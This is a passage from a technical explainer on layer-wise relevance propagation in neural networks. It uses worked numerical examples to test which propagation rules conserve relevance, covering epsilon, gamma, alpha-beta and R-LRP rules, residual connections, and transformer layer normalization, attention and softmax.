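Setting x2 to zero raises the score from 5 to 7, so x2 counts against the output at this input. But when ε exceeds 3, x2 appears to support the output, because the stabilizer suppresses x2's negative contribution through h1, the weaker neuron, more than its contribution through the other path.

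Published values of ε differ by a factor of a million:

- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) sets ε to 0.000001, purely for numerical stability.
- Nyiri and Gibaru compare their own method with the epsilon rule at 0.001 and 0.01.
- *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1 at every layer of a small weather-like forecasting network, and calls this relatively large.
- Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, chose ε = 1 for the final classification layer of a network that detects tumours in tissue images.

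These numbers are hard to interpret without the sizes of the sums they are added to. Multiplying the weights into h1 by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the two-input network's function unchanged. But h1's sum is now 10, so with ε = 1 it loses an eleventh of its relevance instead of half, and the inputs get about 6.2 and −2.1 instead of 3.75 and −0.5. LRP-0 gives 7 and −2 in both cases.

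In the forecasting study, LRP-ε had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, which it would match exactly at ε = 0. The stabilizer therefore left the pattern of relevance largely intact, but correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so it can't measure how much relevance the stabilizer absorbed.

The scale did matter for Hägele and colleagues, who combined heatmaps of many small patches into one picture of the tissue. They normalized the heatmaps together because a patch's total relevance represents the classifier's evidence for cancer. With ε = 1 at the output, a patch with a logit of 9 keeps 8.1 units of relevance and a patch with a logit of 1 keeps 0.5. The ratio between them grows from 9 to 1 to about 16 to 1, even before any loss in lower layers. The totals are therefore no longer proportional to the evidence, although the larger contrast may help a pathologist looking for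 the clearest tumour regions.

### Bounds on attribution values

Since a correct total is compatible with shares of any size, recent work has tried to limit the shares themselves. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, measured how far a conserving backward pass can inflate the sum of absolute relevances. For each layer, let c be the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any neuron, and assume it is below 1. Under the basic rule, the layer multiplies the sum of absolute relevances by at most

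1 + 2c / (1 − c)

At the neuron with contributions of 100 and −99.9, c is 0.999 and the factor is 1,999, which equals 1,000 + 999. For h1 in the two-input network, c is 2/3 and the factor is 5, matching the step from a relevance of 2 to shares of 6 and −4. The factors multiply across layers. If negative contributions reach half the size of the positive ones in every layer, each factor is 3, and ten layers allow growth by a factor of 59,049. This is an upper limit, because shares of opposite sign can cancel where they meet at a lower neuron. Maeß and colleagues' full formula also covers a rule that gives positive contributions extra weight. It adds a parameter γ to the denominator 1 − c, and increasing γ quickly lowers the limit.

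But small values alone don't make an explanation good. Maeß and colleagues point out that spreading the score evenly over all inputs is very stable but gives every class the same map, up to scale. They therefore combine stability with sensitivity, which measures how much explanations of different outputs can differ.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derived limits on the relevance produced by a rule that normalizes positive and negative contributions separately. Each neuron passes 1 + β times its relevance through its positive contributions and −β times through its negative ones. Each denominator sums numbers of only one sign, so nothing in it cancels. Starting from a total of 1, the positive relevances t layers down sum to at most 2^(t−1)·(1 + β)^t however large the network's weights are, which the epsilon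 rule does not guarantee.

All relevances lie between 0 and 1 when β = 0, but with β = 1 the limit after ten layers is 524,288. Independence from the weights therefore doesn't by itself keep the values small.

Binder and colleagues wanted these limits because people often average heatmaps over altered copies of an image, and a narrower range of values requires fewer copies. They compared two independent averages for each of 1,000 images. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with 25 noisy copies per average, the typical gap between the averages was 447 times larger for gradients than for the rule with β = 0. Most of this apparent advantage was a difference in scale, since the ratio fell to 2.2 after they scaled all maps to the same overall size. For β = 1, the same scaling reduced the ratio from 69 to 1.0.

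The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* adds a test that removes the most relevant pixels in each map and measures the drop in the score. The maps did worse when β was too high or γ too low, both of which give negative contributions more influence. All these settings conserve relevance, so conservation can't explain the difference.

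### Avoiding small denominators

*Hidden Monotonicity* takes a more radical approach and rewrites the network so that contributions can't cancel. It splits each layer into a positive and a negative stream, and the resulting model has only non-negative weights, which is why its tiny ε is enough. The cancellation now happens at the output, where the class score is the difference between the two streams. The method starts its backward pass from the positive stream's output alone, so conservation applies to that output and not to the logit.

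Nyiri and Gibaru instead change the divisor. Their Relative LRP, or R-LRP, divides each contribution by the number of inputs to the neuron, M_k, and not by their sum:

R_i←k = (a_i·w_ik / M_k) · R_k

This needs no ε and never divides by a small number in ordinary layers. Nyiri and Gibaru write that the conservation law holds "up to a real factor", meaning the input relevances sum to the output times some number.

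In the two-input network, every M_k is 2. Starting from a score of 5, h1 receives 2·5/2 = 5 and h2 receives 3·5/2 = 7.5. The inputs then receive 11.25 and 2.5, which sum to 13.75, or 2.75 times the score. But any nonzero total equals the score times some number, so this version of the law rules out almost nothing. The number also depends on the input. At x = (2, 4), where the score is 10, the relevances sum to 110, or 11 times the score.

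Local conservation also fails, by a factor that varies between neurons. Each neuron multiplies the relevance it passes down by its own sum divided by M_k, which is 0.5 for h1 and 1.5 for h2. Rescaling the finished heatmap to a total of 5 can't undo this. It gives about 4.1 and 0.9, so x2 again appears to support the output. R-LRP has no ε to choose, but in a fully connected ReLU network it produces the same proportions as the epsilon rule with an ε far larger than any neuron's sum, because both divide every contribution in a layer by practically the same number.

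In residual networks, a shortcut adds each block's input to its output. Because the factors vary, relevance returns along the two branches at different scales, and Nyiri and Gibaru found artifacts in the heatmaps when they simply added the relevance from both. They therefore rescale each branch so that its total relevance is the same at both ends, which requires dividing by a sum of relevances that can be close to zero.

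R-LRP nevertheless did well on their test with handwritten digits. They kept only the pixels with the largest absolute relevance, blacked out the rest, and ran the classifier again. With 5% of the pixels left, accuracy exceeded 98% for every digit. The test depends on the ranking of the pixels, not the sum of their relevances, so a method can pass it even if it has effectively given up conservation.

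## What the different propagation rules conserve

R-LRP doesn't conserve relevance because it divides each contribution by the number of inputs, not by the sum of the contributions. Most other LRP rules conserve relevance in the same way as LRP-0. They replace the contribution a_i·w_ik with some quantity q_ik and divide by the sum of that same quantity:

R_i←k = (q_ik / Σ_h q_hk) · R_k

These fractions sum to 1 for any choice of q_ik, so neuron k passes down exactly R_k unless the denominator is zero. The proof doesn't use the weights or activations, so very different rules can conserve relevance equally well.

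### Same total, different maps

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, collect the common rules in one table. Write w⁺ for a weight if it is positive and for zero otherwise. Four of the rules then fit the formula above:

- The gamma rule uses q_ik = a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺), which multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones as they are.
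- The positive-only rule, also called the z-plus rule, uses q_ik = a_i·w_ik⁺ and ignores negative weights.
- The squared-weight rule uses q_ik = w_ik² and ignores the activations.
- The flat rule uses q_ik = 1, so each of a neuron's n inputs gets R_k/n.

In the two-input network at x = (1, 2), LRP-0 at the output gives the hidden neurons h1 and h2 relevances of 2 and 3. The inputs contribute 3 and −2 to h1, and 1 and 2 to h2. With γ = 1, the gamma rule doubles the positive contributions, so it splits h1's relevance in the ratio 6 to −2, giving 3 and −1. The shares from h2 stay at 1 and 2 because both contributions are positive. The inputs end up with total relevances of 4 and 1.

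| Rule at the hidden layer | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Squared-weight | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

(The alpha-beta rule, in the last row, has a different form and comes later.)

The first three rows belong to one family. For any γ, the gamma rule gives x2 a relevance of 2 − 4/(1 + 3γ) and gives x1 the rest of the 5 units. The rule is the same as LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The relevance of x2 rises from −2 toward +2, changing sign at γ = 1/3, while the total stays at 5.

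The flat rule conserves relevance most reliably because its denominator is the number of inputs, but it ignores the layer's weights and activations. In a fully connected network, using it at the first layer gives every input the same relevance, f(x)/n, whatever the network has learned. Samek and colleagues describe it as a way to deliberately lower a heatmap's resolution.

Adding constraints doesn't necessarily exclude such a map. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, call a heatmap consistent if it conserves the score and has no negative values. They point out that a uniform heatmap meets this definition, and so does one that assigns the whole score to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues' suggested ordering constraint also allows the flat rule, because it permits equal shares.

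### Where the formulas come from

Montavon and colleagues derived the positive-only and squared-weight rules from a Taylor expansion at each neuron, a method called deep Taylor decomposition. They treat a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it and look for a root point, where that function is zero. Each input then receives the function's slope with respect to that input, multiplied by the difference between the input's actual value and its value at the root point. An active ReLU neuron is linear between the two points, so these amounts sum exactly to the neuron's relevance.

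The rules search for the root in different directions. For h1 = 3·x1 − x2 at (1, 2), moving straight toward the origin reaches a root only at (0, 0), which gives LRP-0's contributions of 3 and −2. Moving to the nearest root, (0.7, 2.1), lowers h1 by 0.9 through x1 and by 0.1 through x2, the same proportions as under the squared-weight rule. Lowering only the input with a positive weight leads to (0.67, 2), so x1 gets all the relevance, as under the positive-only rule. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) presents the gamma rule as another choice of search direction.

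Each neuron has its own root point. Under the squared-weight rule, the root point is (0.7, 2.1) for h1 and (−0.5, 0.5) for h2. The finished map therefore doesn't measure the difference between x and any single baseline, although its total is exact.

Montavon and colleagues also derived a rule for inputs with a known range, such as pixels. The rule uses q_ik = a_i·w_ik − l_i·w_ik⁺ − u_i·w_ik⁻, where l_i and u_i are the smallest and largest values that input i can take and w⁻ is the negative part of a weight. Suppose both inputs of the two-input network range from 0 to 2. The rule then assigns a relevance of 3 to x1 and 2 to x2. If the range is 0 to 4 instead, it assigns 2.2 and 2.8. Both maps sum to 5, but raising the upper limit makes x2 more relevant than x1, even though the forward pass doesn't use that limit.

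The squared-weight and range-based rules were both tested on a small network that detects a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. For both, the pixel relevances added up to the output, as the theory predicts. But the squared-weight maps were not perfectly aligned with the digits, while the range-based maps were well aligned.

### When the denominator is zero

The positive-only rule fails at a neuron that has relevance but no positive contributions. Montavon and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every bias to be zero or negative, which they enforced on their digit network throughout training. A neuron without positive contributions then has a sum of at most zero, so its activation is zero and it has no relevance to redistribute. An ordinary network may have positive biases, which can activate a neuron that has no positive contributions, and the rule can't pass that neuron's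 relevance to its inputs.

The proof also assumes that an inactive neuron has no relevance. Whether this holds depends on the rule used in the layer above. At x = (0, 2), h1 is inactive, h2 is 2, and the score is 2. The flat rule at the output still gives h1 and h2 one unit of relevance each. If the hidden layer then uses the positive-only rule, h1's unit disappears because h1 receives no positive contributions from the inputs, so the inputs receive only 1 of the 2 units. The combination fails to conserve relevance even though each rule does so under its usual conditions.

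Negative inputs cause a similar problem. At x = (0, −4), h1 equals 4 because a negative weight multiplies a negative input. The term a_i·w_ik⁺ is zero for both inputs, so the formula that uses it divides by zero. Koenen and Wright instead take the positive part of the whole product a_i·w_ik, which assigns all of h1's relevance to x2. The two formulas agree only if the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

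For the gamma rule, the denominator is always positive at an active ReLU neuron with non-negative inputs and no bias. It can come close to zero where the contributions sum to a negative number, for example at an output. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −1.9 to a logit of −0.9. With γ = 1, the denominator is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, and the inputs receive −18 and 17.1. These sum to −0.9, but the input that raised the logit gets negative relevance and the input that lowered it gets positive relevance. Binder and colleagues warn that too small a γ can bring this denominator close to zero. Their theorem for the gamma rule therefore requires a γ large enough that the negative contributions stay below √γ times the positive ones in magnitude.

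Biases can affect conservation even when no denominator is zero. Samek and colleagues count the bias as an extra input under the gamma and alpha-beta rules, so it absorbs relevance as it does under LRP-0. The squared-weight and flat rules leave the bias out and conserve relevance exactly, whatever its value. Montavon and colleagues also leave it out of the positive-only rule. Counting it would change nothing in their networks, because their biases are negative and so have no positive part. A positive bias would absorb some relevance if it were counted. Under the positive-only rule, biases can therefore absorb positive relevance but never add it, so their effects can't cancel in the way described earlier for LRP-0.

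### Relevance created by the alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. With (·)⁺ and (·)⁻ for the positive and negative parts of a number, it is

R_i←k = (α·(a_i·w_ik)⁺ / Σ_h (a_h·w_hk)⁺ − β·(a_i·w_ik)⁻ / Σ_h (a_h·w_hk)⁻) · R_k

where α − β = 1 and β is zero or positive. Bach and colleagues wrote it with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so β = 1 here corresponds to −1 in their notation. With α = 1 and β = 0, it becomes the positive-only rule.

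If a neuron has contributions of both signs, each fraction sums to 1 over the inputs, and the neuron passes down α − β = 1 times its relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, h1 gives 4 to x1 and −2 to x2, which sum to the 2 it received. But h2 has no negative contributions, so the second fraction is 0/0. If the software sets it to zero, h2 gives 2 to x1 and 4 to x2, a total of 6, although it received only 3. The inputs end up with 6 and 2, which sum to 8 instead of the score of 5.

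The 3 extra units appear because the rule doubles the positive share at h2 and there is no negative share to offset it. In general, a neuron without negative contributions creates β·R_k extra units. Bach and colleagues introduced the rule as a stabilizing method that doesn't leak relevance, and Binder and colleagues give 1 + β − β = 1 as the proof that it conserves relevance. Both claims hold only when a neuron has both positive and negative contributions.

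Even a tiny negative contribution restores the total. If a third input contributed −0.001 to h2, it would receive the entire negative share, about −3 units, and the relevance would again sum to the score. The third input's relevance would then be as large in magnitude as h2's, although it changes the neuron by only 0.001. A bias of −0.001 would receive the same −3 units if it counts as an input, but the heatmap would still total about 8.

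This failure can occur in ordinary networks. Average pooling layers average neighbouring activations, so all their weights are positive, and after a ReLU none of their contributions can be negative. Samek and colleagues note that the rules for linear layers also work for average pooling, but with α = 2 and β = 1 such a layer doubles the relevance it receives.

In the converse case, a neuron has relevance but no positive contributions, so it passes down −β·R_k, which has the opposite sign. For example, an output neuron might have contributions of −1 and −2 and a logit of −3. With α = 2 and β = 1, its inputs receive +1 and +2, so their total relevance is +3 instead of −3. With α = 1 and β = 0, they receive no relevance.

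Binder and colleagues mention that normalizing the attributions can enforce conservation as long as they aren't all zero. For h2, normalizing halves the shares of 2 and 4, which changes the map for the two-input network from (6, 2) to (5, 0). For the logit of −3, it turns +1 and +2 into −1 and −2. It doesn't work when the rule assigns only zeros, as with β = 0, because scaling zeros can't make them sum to −3.

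### When the output is zero

If the score is zero, conservation requires only that the relevances sum to zero. For example, the linear output f = 3·x1 − x2 is zero at x = (1, 3), where the inputs contribute 3 and −3. LRP-0 divides by zero at this point, but its relevances approach 3 and −3 as x2 approaches 3. The positive-only rule assigns zero to both inputs. Both results sum to zero, but only the LRP-0 limit shows that the inputs have strong opposing influences.

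Montavon and colleagues define a consistent heatmap as one whose values are never negative and sum to the score f, so a score of zero makes every pixel zero. They want a blank map in this case because they assume that f is never negative and that zero means the object is absent, leaving nothing to show. A logit of zero doesn't mean that the object is absent, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

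When the output is just below zero, the positive-only rule still conserves the score but can assign relevance with the wrong sign. At x = (1, 3.01), the output is −0.01, and the rule assigns all of it to x1, even though x1 raised the score.

### Skip connections

The rules so far cover layers that each feed only the next. In residual networks (ResNets), a shortcut called a skip connection adds a block's input to its output. At each of these additions, a backward pass must also divide relevance between the skip connection and the layers it bypasses, called the residual branch.

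A gradient passes unchanged into both terms of a sum because the sum's derivative with respect to each term is 1. Passing relevance unchanged into both terms duplicates it. If both branches then conserve the relevance they receive, the total doubles at every residual block. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, so its input relevances would sum to 65,536 times the output score.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with relevance splitting. Symmetric splitting sends half of the relevance down each branch. Ratio-based splitting divides it in proportion to the absolute values of the skip connection's output, s, and the residual branch's output, m, so the skip connection receives |s| / (|s| + |m|) of the relevance.

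Suppose s = 4 and m = −3, so their sum is 1, and let the relevance of the sum also be 1:

| Treatment of the addition | Skip connection | Residual branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied to both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Symmetric splitting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ratio-based splitting | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1 |

LRP-0 also conserves relevance here, but its shares become very large when the two terms nearly cancel. Using absolute values prevents this, but it gives the residual branch positive relevance even when that branch lowers the sum. Otsuki and colleagues say that the original LRP can handle skip connections that leave the input unchanged, but doesn't apply directly to those that rescale it to match the block's output.

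They also considered sending all the relevance through the residual branch when the skip connection leaves its input unchanged. Both this rule and ratio-based splitting conserve the total, so conservation was no reason to prefer either. They chose ratio-based splitting for every skip connection based on preliminary experiments.

The relevances that reach the pixels still concentrate too heavily in irrelevant regions, so Otsuki and colleagues round them to a small number of evenly spaced levels before producing the final heatmap. Because rounding doesn't preserve sums, the conservation guarantee covers the backward pass but not the final heatmap.

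### Conditions for each rule

The conditions below apply to every neuron with nonzero relevance. They ignore biases, which absorb additional relevance under any rule that treats them as inputs.

| Rule | Conserves exactly if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | The reweighted contributions don't sum to zero | The shares are undefined, and near zero they become very large |
| Alpha-beta, β > 0 | The neuron has both positive and negative contributions | Without negative ones, β·R_k is created; without positive ones, α·R_k is lost and −β·R_k is passed down |
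| Positive-only | The neuron has a positive contribution | All of R_k is lost |
| Squared-weight | At least one weight is not zero | All of R_k is lost |
| Flat | The neuron has at least one input | Cannot occur |
| Addition at a skip connection | The shares of the two branches sum to 1 | Copying to both branches creates another R_k |

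## Where conservation breaks in transformers

The proof that LRP-0 conserves relevance covers neurons that add up their inputs with fixed weights. Transformers also multiply activations by each other and divide them by quantities that depend on the same activations, and the proof covers neither operation.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer computes three more lists for every token, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives an attention logit, and a softmax turns these logits into attention weights that are positive and sum to one. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Between such steps, layer normalization subtracts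 the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers at a similar scale throughout the network.

### What gradient times input sums to

A theorem of Euler's predicts what these operations do to the total. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number t multiplies its output by t^k, so that f(t·x) = t^k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives

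Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i = k·f(x)

The left side is the sum of gradient times input, so the attributions add up to k times the output. The hidden neurons of the original two-input network, h1 = 3·x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2 near x = (1, 2), can illustrate three degrees:

| Output | At (1, 2) | At (2, 4) | Degree | Gradient times input at (1, 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·h1 + h2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 7 and −2 | 5 |
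| h1·h2 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 10 and −4 | 6 |
| h1 / (h1 + h2) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |

A ReLU network without bias terms has degree 1, which is why gradient times input is complete for it. The product of two activations has degree 2, so its attributions sum to twice the output. The ratio of two activations has degree 0, because doubling both leaves it unchanged, so its attributions sum to zero.

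The same calculation applies to LRP. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend the basic rule to any differentiable function f_j by using its derivatives at x in place of weights:

R_i←j = x_i·∂f_j/∂x_i · R_j / f_j(x)

For a neuron that adds up weighted inputs, the derivatives are the weights, so the rule is LRP-0. For a function of degree k, the inputs receive k·R_j in total. The remaining (1 − k)·R_j goes to an implicit bias, which is the part of f_j(x) that the derivatives at x don't account for. It absorbs relevance as an ordinary bias does, but it isn't a parameter of the network, and its size changes with the input.

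### Layer normalization

Layer normalization divides each centred number by √(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the token's numbers. This ε belongs to the network itself and is separate from LRP's stabilizer. If ε were zero, the division would have degree 0 and pass no relevance down at all. With ε included, the implicit bias absorbs the fraction

Var / (Var + ε)

Achtibat and colleagues credit this result to Ali and colleagues (2022). It follows from scaling the centred inputs by t, which turns an output y_j/√(Var + ε) into t·y_j/√(t²·Var + ε). The total relevance the inputs receive is the slope of that expression at t = 1, which equals the original output times ε/(Var + ε). With the common values Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about a millionth of the output's relevance. A larger ε in the network increases the relevance that reaches the inputs, but a larger stabilizer in the backward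 pass absorbs more of it.

Many transformers apply a normalization just before the output layer, and all the relevance has to pass through it. Gradient times input sums to almost zero at the input to this normalization, however large the logit is. The sum may be larger at the embeddings, because skip connections carry activations around the earlier normalizations. Doubling the embeddings therefore changes the balance between the skip connections and the layers they bypass. But the sum at the embeddings has no fixed relation to the logit.

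According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ali and colleagues proposed fixing this by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. The division then becomes multiplication by a fixed number, which has degree 1, and each output passes all its relevance to the input in the same position. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the ordinary epsilon rule can handle it. If the layer also adds a trained constant, that constant absorbs relevance like any other bias.

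Holding the divisor constant restores the relevance total by ignoring the divisor's dependence on the inputs. RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm, skips the mean subtraction and divides each input by the root mean square of all the inputs. For inputs of 1 and 7, the divisor is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the first output is 1/5 = 0.2 and depends on both inputs.

| Treatment of the divisor | From x1 = 1 | From x2 = 7 | Sum |
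|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated | 0.196 | −0.196 | 0 |
| Held constant | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Setting x2 to zero would shrink the divisor and raise the first output from 0.2 to 1.41. Yet the treatment that conserves relevance gives x2 no share of this output. The treatment that loses all the relevance at least gives x2 the correct sign, which is negative.

Achtibat and colleagues show that the rule of treating the divisor as constant can also be derived within deep Taylor decomposition, by expanding around an all-zero input. At that point, each output depends only on its own input, with slope 1/√ε, so dropping the implicit bias assigns all of the output's relevance to that input. But the expansion approximates the layer poorly at the actual input. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope is 1,000, so the expansion gives a first output of 1,000 instead of 0.2.

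### Products of activations

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Both products have degree 2 in the activations, so a rule based on derivatives creates relevance. Achtibat and colleagues give the general case, in which gradient times input for a product of N factors sums to N times the product.

A uniform rule corrects this by giving each of the N factors in a product 1/N of the relevance. One derivation of the rule uses the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over all possible orders of adding the inputs to a baseline. With a baseline of zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, so every factor has the same average effect.

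Suppose a head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, attends to two tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and −8. The terms are 3 and −2, and the output is 1. If the output's relevance is also 1, the uniform rule first divides it between the terms in proportion, giving 3 and −2, and then splits each term's share equally between the weight and the value. The attention weights get 1.5 and −1, and so do the values, for a total of 1. Without the halving, both would get 3 and −2, and the total would be 2. The uniform rule corrects the total, but the terms still partly cancel, so some shares are larger than the output's relevance.

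The equal split is one of many that conserve relevance, and it depends on the baseline. A head that attends equally to two tokens regardless of its input gives each a weight of 0.5, which is arguably a more natural baseline for an attention weight than zero. With that baseline and a value baseline of zero, the Shapley split of the term 0.75·4 = 3 gives 0.5 to the weight and 2.5 to the value, instead of 1.5 each.

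### The softmax dispute

The softmax is not homogeneous of any degree, because multiplying the attention logits by t changes the weights by amounts that depend on the logits. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ali and colleagues favour strict conservation and argue that a linear decomposition of a nonlinear function should usually have no bias term. They hold the attention weights constant, so all of a head's relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys, even though the queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to.

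Achtibat and colleagues accept the argument for normalization and for products, which output zero when their inputs are zero. A softmax over N logits outputs 1/N for each when all the logits are zero, and they treat this as a kind of bias. They therefore let an implicit bias absorb part of the relevance. If x_i are the logits, s_i the resulting attention weights, and R_i the relevances of those weights, logit i receives

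x_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j)

Suppose a relevance of 1 arrives at the first of two attention weights and 0 at the second:

| Attention logits | Attention weights | Relevance of the logits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0) | 0.27 |
| (11, 10) | (0.73, 0.27) | (2.96, −2.69) | 0.27 |
| (0, −1) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0, 0.27) | 0.27 |
| (−3, 0) | (0.05, 0.95) | (−2.86, 0) | −2.86 |
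| (10, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.0005, 0) | 0.0005 |

The first three rows differ only by a constant added to both logits, which does not change the softmax output. The total relevance stays at 0.27, but the individual relevances depend heavily on the constant. With logits of (0, −1), the second token's logit receives all 0.27.

Whether this affects the finished explanation depends on where the constant comes from. If a bias in the keys adds 10 to both logits, the next step of the backward pass assigns the extra 2.69 and −2.69 to that bias, and they cancel. But if both tokens contain a feature that adds 10 to their logits, the tokens keep the inflated shares, although the feature has no effect on where the head attends.

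Summing the rule over all logits gives

Σ_i x_i·R_i − (Σ_i s_i·x_i)·(Σ_j R_j)

Conservation requires this total to equal Σ_j R_j, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. With two tokens and all the relevance on one attention weight, the total can't exceed about 28% of the incoming relevance. It can also be negative, as in the fourth row, where the implicit bias absorbs 3.86 units of relevance although only 1 arrived.

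Later papers nevertheless build on this rule as if it conserved relevance. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, reprint the rule and state that relevance is conserved at every operation. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that a method built on AttnLRP conserves relevance by assuming that the standard rules already do. Achtibat and colleagues are more careful and acknowledge that the absorbed relevance technically violates conservation, but they count that relevance as preserved by treating the bias as an extra neuron, as Bach and colleagues did.

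#### What happens when conservation is enforced

Achtibat and colleagues also object to enforcing conservation at the softmax on numerical grounds. One way to enforce it is to pass each attention weight's relevance straight to its logit, which may be zero even when the weight is positive. If a logit of zero is the sum of contributions of 2 and −2 and receives a relevance of 0.5, the epsilon rule with ε = 10⁻⁶ assigns a relevance of one million to one contribution and minus one million to the other. Spreading the implicit bias equally over the logits creates the same problem.

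In one demonstration, a language model read a passage about Mount Everest and had to say how high climbers got in 1922. Both ways of enforcing conservation produced relevance values of up to about 10¹⁵ in magnitude, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

They did so with the attention weights held constant, too. The instability is therefore evidence against two ways of enforcing conservation, but not against the one Ali and colleagues proposed. Achtibat and colleagues object to that method because it leaves out the queries and keys. In the Everest example, the method also put a lot of relevance on the marker at the start of the text and on words such as "attracts", while AttnLRP ranked the correct token highest. For image transformers, though, Achtibat and colleagues recommend stopping relevance at the softmax when speed matters.

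A third way to enforce conservation is to leave the implicit bias out of the denominator, but this can reverse signs, as it did with ordinary biases. With logits of (1, 0), raising the first logit lowers the second attention weight, and the first logit's contribution to that weight is −0.20. No other contribution is nonzero, so the denominator is also −0.20. The ratio is therefore 1, and the first logit receives all of the second weight's relevance with a positive sign.

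#### The cost to the values

The dispute looks different for a whole attention head, because the product rule has already sent half of the relevance toward the softmax. Take attention logits of (1, 0), values of 2 and 0, and a relevance of 1 at the head's output. The first token supplies the entire output, so all relevance goes to its value and its logit:

| Method | First value | First logit | Total |
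|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives throughout, no halving | 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| AttnLRP | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Attention weights held constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform rule, softmax passes relevance straight down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first logit matters in this head, since lowering it from 1 to 0 would reduce the output by about a third. Only the method that holds the attention weights constant assigns it zero relevance.

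If both values are 2, the output is 2 for any attention weights, because the weights sum to one. AttnLRP correctly gives the logits no relevance, because the relevance reaching the softmax output is proportional to the attention weights, which makes R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j zero for every token. Passing relevance straight through the softmax would give half of it to the logits, which have no effect. But AttnLRP still gives the values only half of the relevance, although they account for the whole output, and the implicit bias absorbs the other half. Holding the attention weights constant would give the values all of the relevance, which is correct here but wrong when the attention pattern matters.

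AttnLRP also passes almost no relevance to the logits when attention is nearly certain, as in the last row of the earlier table. The slope of the softmax is close to zero there, although lowering the logit from 10 to 0 would cut the attention weight from almost 1 to 0.5. Achtibat and colleagues note that some relevance still gets through attention via the values. If LRP started from a class probability instead of a logit, the softmax could stop the backward pass. To prevent this, they suggest dividing the logits by a larger temperature before taking the softmax. Dividing the logits (10, 0) by 10 lets 27% of the relevance through, but the probability being explained is then 0.73 instead of almost 1.

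### Relevance in positional embeddings

Attention alone ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers must represent position separately, often by adding a positional embedding, a list of numbers specific to each position, to the token's embedding. The relevance that reaches this sum must then be divided between the two embeddings, which Bakish and colleagues do with the epsilon rule. They point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the positional share and therefore don't conserve total relevance.

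They measured this share in DeiT, an image transformer that comes in three sizes, and found that it was 16.75% of the total relevance for the smallest model, 22.39% for the middle one and 9.22% for the largest. These percentages may not equal the gap between the heatmap's total and the logit, because the method discards negative values when it adds up the final map. If a token's embedding contributes 2 to the sum and its positional embedding contributes −1, the epsilon rule divides a relevance of 1 into 2 and −1. Leaving out the positional share then raises the total from 1 to 2.

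A learned positional embedding is the same whichever token is in that position, so it absorbs relevance much as a bias does. Unlike most biases, it belongs to a particular patch or word, and Bakish and colleagues add its relevance to that token's. They report that maps of positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP in many of their tests. Someone who asks which patches influenced the prediction may want positional relevance in the heatmap, but someone who asks which image content did may not.

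Many language models encode position inside attention instead, by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a second input and use AttnLRP's uniform rule to assign it half the relevance of each rotated query and key. This step conserves total relevance exactly, but the equal split is a convention, since even a rotation of zero degrees, which changes nothing, would receive half.

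The proof of conservation shows that the relevance assigned to the rotations plus the relevance passed further down equals the relevance received. It assumes that the other rules conserve relevance, so it doesn't account for relevance the softmax has already absorbed.

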